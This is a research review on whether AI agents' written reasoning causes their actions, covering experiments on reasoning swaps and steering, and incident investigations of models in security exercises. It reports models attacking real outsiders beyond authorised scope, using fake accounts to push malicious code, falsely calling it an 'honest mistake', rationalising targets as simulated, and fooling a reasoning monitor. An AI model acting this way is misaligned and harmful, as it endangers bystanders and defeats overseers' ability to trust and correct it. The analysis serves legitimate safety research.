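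Training also affects how strongly a model responds to inserted reasoning. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), a model chose between two ALFWorld actions after reading a plausible but wrong argument for one of them. The original model followed the argument in 81.75% of 400 cases, while a version trained to judge actions followed it in 28.25%. The trained version's accuracy still fell from 86.5% to 80.75% without its own reasoning, so a model that resists someone else's bad argument may still depend partly on its own reasoning.

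### The file-lock experiment

In October 2026, Mouseli and Moayedi published the most thorough of these tests on an agent. They built a small file system with three log files and `report.txt`, each either locked or unlocked. The agent has to move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave `report.txt` locked at the end. It has eight turns and issues one command per turn.

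The agent sees at the start which files are locked. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file and reports which file it was, but not whether it is now locked. If `beta.log` starts locked and the job toggles it twice, it is locked again. The agent can use a turn to check a file, or it can work out the file's state from the history, which always stays in the prompt.

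Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B can both answer with or without reasoning, so the researchers could switch reasoning off without changing the model. They also varied how much of the earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. They mainly measured the share of attempts to move or delete a file that targeted a locked file.

| Condition | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| Reasoning at every turn, earlier reasoning and replies deleted | 1.9% | 4.8% |
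| Reasoning at every turn, earlier replies kept but not the reasoning | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Reasoning at every turn, all of it kept | 1.4% | 3.4% |

Qwen3-8B completed the task in about 75% of runs with reasoning and 44% without, so reasoning didn't just make the agents more timid. The results in the last three rows are also similar, which means most of the benefit came from reasoning the agent wrote just before it acted.

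#### Filler and a correct state table

To test whether the content mattered, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved moments for each model and placed different texts before the command. The table shows how many of the attempts to move or delete a file were violations. These rates are not comparable with those from complete runs because all the saved moments come from the third turn or later.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
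|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 | 21 of 52 |
| Dots, as long as the agent's own reasoning | 27 of 58 | 21 of 53 |
| The agent's reasoning from another run | 23 of 28 | 10 of 25 |
| A correct table of every file's lock and location | 32 of 101 | 20 of 128 |
| The agent's own reasoning | 3 of 52 | 2 of 46 |

Only the agent's own reasoning about the current history brought violations close to zero. Dots did not lower the violation rate per attempt. Fluent reasoning about the wrong history didn't lower it either, and for Qwen3-8B the rate rose to 82%.

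More surprisingly, the agent often moved a file that the correct table listed as locked, even though it no longer had to work out anything about the locks. It also made many more attempts, so Qwen3-8B committed more violations in total than with no text, although its violation rate per attempt fell.

Keeping track of the locks was only part of the problem. In Qwen3-8B's complete runs without reasoning, 112 violations involved log files. In 106 of them, the agent broke the rule even though the last value it had seen for that file was "locked" and the job had not toggled it since. Reasoning seems to have helped the agent apply the rule as well as track changes to the locks.

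#### Reasoning that contradicts the history

The researchers then created pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file started out locked. They had the agent reason about each version separately, then swapped the reasoning between the two.

Given its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the file in the locked version and moved it in 45 of 114 pairs in the unlocked version. Given the locked history with the reasoning from the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, even though the history contradicted that reasoning. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the history affected whether the agent moved the file in at most two pairs. Qwen3.5-9B behaved the same way, moving the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs when given the reasoning from the unlocked version.

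Swapping the reasoning also changed Qwen3-8B's actions when the job had toggled the file, so that the agent had to update the opening value. The agent moved a locked file in 39 of 122 pairs with swapped reasoning, compared with 4 with its own. The swap changed little for Qwen3.5-9B in this case, probably because its own reasoning rarely led it to move the file even when the file was unlocked (12 of 303 pairs).

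A smaller edit, which changed only the statements about the lock, altered the agent's decision to move the file in only one pair. The rest of the reasoning presumably still contained the plan, and the agent followed that plan even though the edited statements now contradicted it.

#### Notes that go out of date

Earlier reasoning can also influence later actions if it stays in the prompt. Mouseli and Moayedi chose moments when the agent had correctly noted that a log file was unlocked, then announced that the job had toggled the lock. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases when its old notes were in the prompt, and in 10 when they were not.

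New reasoning reduced the problem, but with notes and new reasoning, Qwen3-8B still moved the file in 21 cases. In all 21, the job had also toggled the same file earlier, and the agent may have mixed up the announcements. In a new comparison, these errors fell from 26 to 13 when the announcements were numbered.

Notes that were still correct did help. Accurate notes that a file was locked reduced the non-reasoning agent's unsafe moves from 19 to 3 of 75. In longer, sixteen-turn runs, keeping all the earlier reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%, even though the model also reasoned at every turn.

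This makes it harder for a coder to find the source of a bad action, because the thought that produced it may be several steps back. A coder using Bouzenia and Pradel's five links would miss the influence of an old note unless the agent repeated it just before acting.

### When the choice settles in a grid world

*The belief-action gap in language model agents*, also from October 2026, describes experiments on when an agent's choice forms. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. At each step it sees the whole grid but none of its earlier moves, writes its reasoning, and then chooses left, right, up or down.

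The study's title refers to the value an agent loses by not choosing the action that best fits its beliefs and preferences. For a chosen action a, the gap is

R = max over a′ of E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

Here s is a possible state of the game, T(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a, and g is the value of that state to the agent. E is the average over the possible states, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. The researchers estimated these beliefs from the model's internal activations and inferred the values from its choices.

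Suppose the estimates give a 70% chance that the agent believes it is on square X and a 30% chance that it believes it is on square Y. Going right would be worth 1.0 from X and 0.2 from Y, or 0.76 on average. Going up would be worth 0.4 from X and 0.8 from Y, or 0.52 on average. If the agent goes up, the gap is 0.24.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 when the researchers forced an action before any reasoning to 0.268 after reasoning. The researchers interpret this as greater consistency between beliefs and actions. But they inferred the values from the agent's own actions, separately for each condition. The resulting value model predicted 29.2% of unseen actions before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four actions. A value model that predicts the chosen actions better tends to give a smaller gap, so part of the fall may come from better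 value estimates.

The estimates of the agent's position got worse after reasoning, matching the exact square 13.1% of the time, compared with 34.8% before. The smaller gap therefore did not come from a more accurate representation of the grid. Perhaps the last words of the reasoning carry more information about the coming move than about the agent's position.

#### Settling before the text commits

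The evidence on timing is more direct. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at up to 80 points per decision, required an immediate action and recorded the probability of each direction. They defined commitment as the earliest point after which the most probable action never changes. Across 1,276 decisions, the median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning.

In 753 decisions, the agent wrote an identifiable sentence committing itself to an action. The preferred action had settled before that sentence in all but one decision, by a median of 523 tokens. This lead may be somewhat overstated, because a sentence counts as the commitment only if the agent names no other direction afterwards. An agent that wrote "so I'll go right" and then remarked that the way up was blocked would appear to have committed later than it did.

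The text also changed around the commitment point. A model classified 68% of the sentences before that point as describing the grid and 25% as solving the problem, compared with 29% and 45% of the sentences after it. Much of the apparent problem-solving therefore came after the preferred move had stopped changing.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found signs of a choice even earlier. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of two small reasoning models to predict whether a model would call a tool. Using activations from before the model had written any reasoning, the classifier achieved an AUROC above 90% on both benchmarks. The score may be high partly because the cases were obvious, since a model is unlikely to call a tool when none of those available match the request.

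The researchers then pushed the activations towards the opposite choice. At the strongest setting, this changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the push. Pushing in an unrelated direction changed none. In one case, a user asked for a song, but the only available tool was for setting the volume. The unaltered model wrote that it couldn't play music. The altered model wrote about the same problem in its reasoning, but argued that setting the volume must be the right action and set it to 100. The researchers kept pushing the activations while the model wrote its reasoning, so the experiment doesn't establish that the choice was fixed before the reasoning began.

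#### Transplanted reasoning

In the grid world, the researchers also combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. They did this 396 times, using roughly the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the borrowed reasoning, and then made the model choose a move. The model gave the move that had originally followed the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move that had originally followed the prompt.

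It is surprising that transplanting a tenth of the reasoning was enough, because in ordinary runs the eventual move had an average probability of only 0.35 over the first tenth. The difference may come from which decisions the researchers paired. The early part of a trace also mostly describes the grid, so the transplant may have misled the agent about its position rather than about what to do there.

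The researchers could also redirect the agent by appending a single sentence saying that the second most likely action was the correct one. If the eventual action had a probability below 0.7 at that point, the agent's preference always switched to the suggested action. Even at 0.95 or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases. Since the agent had to act immediately, it may have mostly been repeating the last thing in its prompt. Given more time to reason, it might have rejected the suggestion.

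### How reasoning can steer a choice that has already settled

The results of these two studies can both be true, although they seem to conflict. In the file-lock experiment, swapping in different reasoning led to a different action. In the grid world, forcing the model to act before it had finished reasoning showed that the second half of its unaltered reasoning usually left its preferred action unchanged. Later reasoning may be able to change an action but not do so because it keeps supporting the same choice.

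The first half of the reasoning also helped determine the agent's move in the grid world. Before the agent had written anything, its eventual move had an average probability of 0.34, not far above the 0.25 of a random guess, and the preferred action changed six times on average before it settled. The point where it settled is visible only in hindsight, because even when the eventual action had a probability above 0.9, the preference still changed at least once more in 8.9% of cases. So although later reasoning only confirms most choices, it may have caught an error in a few others.

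In both experiments, the agents also seem to have followed the text's recommended action more closely than its stated facts. Changing the stated facts about a lock had almost no effect, and a correct table of the locks didn't prevent violations, whereas swapping the whole argument or inserting a recommendation had a large effect. This agrees with the poker results, where models almost always carried out the decision they had just written.

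The conclusion of a written thought can cause an action even if the reasons in the thought did not lead the model to that conclusion. Researchers who test only whether changing the text changes the action could find a strong causal link and wrongly infer that the stated reasons were the real ones. To test the reasons, they need to change a premise, remove the conclusion and let the model continue from there.

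### When reasoning carries the computation

In September 2026, Jia and Mu ran almost exactly this test in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, though on single questions rather than agents. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They recorded how often the final answer became wrong.

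| Questions | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Errors carried through to Gemma's answers more often on the sets where its normal accuracy was lower (accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%). The same pattern held among the 29 MMLU subjects, which all use one format. Errors carried through at rates from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. The model could usually answer easy questions without the corrupted step but had little other basis for answering hard ones.

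The exact rates are less certain. Two people labelled a random sample and found that errors had carried through in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. The order of the three sets stayed the same.

Jia and Mu also attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and only 0.8% to the type of corruption, but these shares depend on how they ranked the tasks. On multistep arithmetic, which they ranked as most difficult, a wrong number carried through in 64.5% of cases and a misleading sentence in only 18.6%. The type of corruption clearly mattered there, presumably because a wrong number enters the calculation directly.

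How difficult a problem is depends on the model. Llama was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets and carried errors through more often. Lanham and colleagues found something similar in addition problems, where larger models were more likely to give the same answer with and without reasoning, as were models of any given size when the sums were easier. DeepSeek-R1-Distill is an exception. It was less accurate than Gemma but carried fewer errors through on the two harder sets, perhaps because it learned in training to check its work.

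Hint tests also give different results when the hint is hard to use. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, repeated an Anthropic test that gives a model a problem too hard for it and a hint to the answer, but made many of the hints harder to use. One hint gave the answer as a formula that added 4,002 to the number of characters in a Latin phrase.

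METR examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning, and found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its working nor mentioned the clue. Models often didn't mention simple clues. METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to rely on the clues at all, so the rates may differ in ordinary use. A plausible explanation for the result is that if a model can't do a calculation without writing it down, the calculation has to appear in the text in some form.

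The difficulty of an agent's task can change from one step to the next. The agent probably needs little reasoning to open a file that the user has named, and the thought before that action may have no effect on it. When the agent has to work out how a lock works after several toggles, the thought is much more likely to have produced the action, even though a coder might mark the thought and action as matching in both steps.

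### Small open models

Most of this evidence comes from small models with downloadable weights. The file-lock, grid-world, tool-calling and corrupted-step experiments relied mainly on models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. One reason is that researchers have to insert text into the reasoning or read the model's activations, which outsiders can rarely do with the strongest models. METR tested Claude Opus 4, but by changing the prompt rather than the reasoning.

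It is hard to say how the results would change with scale. Mouseli and Moayedi tested Qwen3 models of several sizes, and reasoning reduced violations in all of them, by 20.5 percentage points in the 8B model and 11.5 in the 14B model. The reduction was smaller in the 14B model partly because it made fewer violations without reasoning. A much stronger model might handle this file system without writing anything down. But people give stronger models harder tasks, and the models may again depend on written reasoning to do them. The companies that host these models have the raw traces and could run the swap test on those harder tasks.

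## Judging reported reasoning in real cases

In 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran similar experiments on Claude Mythos 5, a much stronger model. They ran them because the model had attacked real people and systems during security tests while writing that its targets were simulated. Both organisations had to decide how much weight to give those statements as evidence, and both could read the model's full reasoning, which Anthropic's customers can't.

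### The attack on a software maintainer

UK AISI's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs.

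In the most serious run, Mythos 5 failed to get in by permitted means and searched GitHub for related projects. It chose one whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise, submitted a harmful change to the code, and used fake accounts to press for approval. The maintainer never approved the change, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. The model had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas".

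Axios's *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that AISI was not yet sure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. The agent may have mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. It may have concluded that the person was simulated because that allowed it to continue, or it may have been going to attack regardless of what it concluded. The transcript could look the same in each case. A coder using Bouzenia and Pradel's five links would probably mark most of the thought-action pairs as aligned, since an agent that calls its target simulated and then attacks it is acting consistently with its stated thought.

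### Replaying the incident with more evidence

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes how AISI tried to tell these readings apart. On long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its earlier transcript with a summary and works from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful code, replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 clarifications. Some clarifications corrected supposed evidence that the maintainer was part of the exercise. Others stated outright that the maintainer was outside the authorised scope and that an attack would affect real people.

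The model then resumed the task for up to 50 turns, while a program without internet access made up realistic results for its commands. In separate copies, the researchers asked the model about the maintainer instead of letting it continue.

Once it had about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued attacking in all 25 replays. This count includes preparing an attack as well as attempting one, so a narrower definition might give a lower figure. Five of the six other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. The gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

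Mythos 5's answer to a direct question about harm doesn't establish that it knew it would harm someone when it acted. The question forces the model to consider harm, but during the task it could pass over the clarifications without discussing them. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm. Failing to consider harm is also a serious fault, but a different one from considering harm and disregarding it.

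The summary may have contributed too. Even with all 16 clarifications, it included a ranked list of next steps for continuing the attack, below the statement that the target was out of scope. When the researchers added a section with an instruction not to attack, the agent attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

Three attacks after such an instruction are still alarming. But the drop from 25 resembles the file-lock results, where agents followed the action a text recommended more closely than the facts it stated. Replays that kept the clarifications but deleted the list of next steps would show how much of the attack came from the old plan.

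### Bad arguments for a convenient conclusion

Mythos 5 often produced arguments that the maintainer was simulated when asked whether they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 types of argument that they judged clearly invalid, then had Claude Opus 5 check the models' answers for each type. This closely resembles open coding followed by machine coding, although Opus 5 was also one of the models tested.

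The most common argument was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so the maintainer must be an AI agent planted as a target. Many human developers have such a file because they use the assistant. Another argument was that a proper exercise would never involve attacking a real outsider, which assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. Some answers cited dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

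Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They point out that Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. They also found that every invalid argument supported the conclusion that let the model continue.

The comparison between models is the better evidence. The maintainer was a real person, and bad arguments tend to support wrong answers, so one would expect most of them to favour simulation even if the model had no motive to conclude that. A useful control would be an exercise with a simulated maintainer. If the model then rarely made bad arguments that the maintainer was real, the case for a bias would be stronger.

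The timing of the answers gives some further support. In the 25 replays with all the clarifications, the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. The longer its attack went on, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. In 18 of the replays, Opus 5 judged that the results of the agent's commands were evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise. It judged that they gave no evidence in six and supported a link in one. New evidence is therefore unlikely to explain the change in Mythos 5's answers.

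Everything in the replays was simulated. Mythos 5's answer would have been reasonable if it had noticed this, but only 9% of the replays show it considering whether its tool results were simulated.

### Belief, permission and a change of mind

Anthropic had already changed its mind about a similar question after Claude models broke into real systems during several earlier exercises run with an outside partner. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that the models had apparently broken in because they believed their targets were part of the simulation. In September, it wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on the model's own statements.

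For the second assessment, Anthropic reran models from points within the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation while publishing a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. When there were clearer signs that the internet was real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In several places in its original reasoning, it had noted that the next step would work whether or not the environment was real.

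The statement that the environment was simulated therefore looks more like a false justification than a cause. It must have had some influence, though, because unambiguous evidence that the environment was real stopped the attack.

Separate copies of Mythos 5 also read the individual command outputs without the rest of the transcript, and were much more likely to take the outputs as signs of a real system. Anthropic treats this as evidence of bias in the original run. Bias may not explain all of the difference, because these copies would not have seen the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access.

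Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In its reasoning, the model correctly identified the company as real but assumed it was in scope. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked significantly less often, so its assumption about permission seems to have helped produce the action. Mythos 5's claim about simulation had much less influence on its actions, and a coder with only the two transcripts could not have known this.

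In another run, an unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. It wrongly concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet and began its attack. Later it realised its mistake and stopped immediately. The realisation appears to have changed the model's action, but in most reruns the model continued attacking. One transcript isn't enough to tell whether the model rarely realises its mistake or often realises it and carries on.

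Anthropic also examined the models' internal activations and found weak evidence that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. This is not enough to conclude that the model knew the truth and wrote something else.

### Reasons for holding back

People also have to interpret an agent's words when it does nothing wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security exercises and recorded how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider. They also used a classifier to sort the reasons models gave in their reasoning when they did not go through with an attack.

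| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
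| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, so a coder who counted only attempted deliveries would find no difference between them. But GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested attacks on outsiders, which Opus 5.5 never did. If the models' stated reasons are accurate, GPT-5.5 might well attack outsiders in an exercise where doing so was easier, and Opus 5.5 would not. Researchers could test this by removing the obstacles and running both models again.

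Another reason the low scores of the newer Claude models are hard to interpret is that those models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI says it can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the test.

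Some evidence supports Anthropic's view. In its September assessment, Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. But when Anthropic replicated an incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The 30% is not comparable with the 1% and 0.3% in the table because the tasks and definitions differ, and none of these figures is a good estimate of how the models behave in ordinary use.

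GPT-6 Astra has the opposite problem. In 89% of its runs it wrote, again correctly, that its tool results were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, but they are weaker evidence that it would attack someone it believed was real.

### Text with another author or from another time

Summaries of reasoning can make an agent appear to act against its stated reasoning when it did not. When Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident with summarised reasoning, they found refusals to continue in 15% to 45% of transcripts, depending on the model. One such refusal had also appeared in the original incident. A coder would naturally conclude that the agent refused and then attacked anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues think the refusals came from the separate model that writes the summaries, which had apparently declined to summarise the material.

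The researchers used full traces to study the models' reasoning. Most runs of the 100 exercises for Mythos 5 and Opus 5 came with only summaries, so the researchers ran each exercise once more with full reasoning. For these two models, the attack rates and the stated reasons in the table therefore come from different runs. That is acceptable for comparing averages, but the stated reasons can't explain any particular attack in the main set.

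A model's answers after a task are also hard to interpret. During the exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it said in 45% of its answers that the exercise was at least partly an alignment test. The question may have prompted the idea, or the model may have had it while working without writing it down. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

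An agent may also describe its work to people during the run. In AISI's incident, an outside developer warned that the submitted code was malicious. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake" and made it look as though it had fixed the code while trying to add the harmful part again. Such a message is an action rather than a thought, and a coder can compare it with the code the agent submitted.

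The agent in the invented umbrella run also falsely wrote that there were no duplicates, but it may have misread its own results. Misreading is a much less plausible explanation for Mythos 5, which used false identities and put back the code it had supposedly removed.

Training could make even a complete trace misleading. Suppose a developer collects successful runs and has another model look at each action and write a new thought to go before it. The thoughts would fit the actions because the model had already seen them. An agent trained on these runs might learn to write thoughts that closely match its actions, whether or not it relied on those thoughts when acting. Its low mismatch rate would then partly reflect how the developer prepared the data. It would be risky to conclude that this agent's reasoning guides its actions more than the reasoning of an agent with a higher rate.

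### Labels that do not assume a motive

A coder can label all these episodes without deciding what went on inside the model. The labels below are illustrations and do not come from AISI or Anthropic.

| What the record contains | Suitable label | Label that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 calls the maintainer a persona, then attacks | Action fits thought; premise lacks support | Believes the target is simulated |
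| Mythos 5 notes that a step would work in a real or simulated environment, then takes it | Acts without settling whether the target is real | Knows the target is real |
| Opus 4.7 identifies a real company, then attacks it | Assumes permission without checking | Ignores a lack of permission |
| The research model decides that the internet is real, then stops | Revises premise, then stops | Stops because the target is real |
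| A summary contains a refusal, and the attack continues | Refusal, author uncertain | Refuses, then attacks anyway |
| Mythos 5 tells a developer that it made an honest mistake, then tries to add the harmful code again | False report of a correction | Makes an honest mistake |

The first episode needs two labels because the coder has to compare the action with the thought, and the thought with the evidence available at the time. The second comparison is harder when the agent argues well. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, and it would have missed Mythos 5's malicious package because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

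Coders can guard against this by judging the evidence before they read the thought. Järviniemi and colleagues did something similar when they gave Opus 5 the commands and results from the replays, without Mythos 5's reasoning, and asked whether the evidence linked the maintainer to the exercise.
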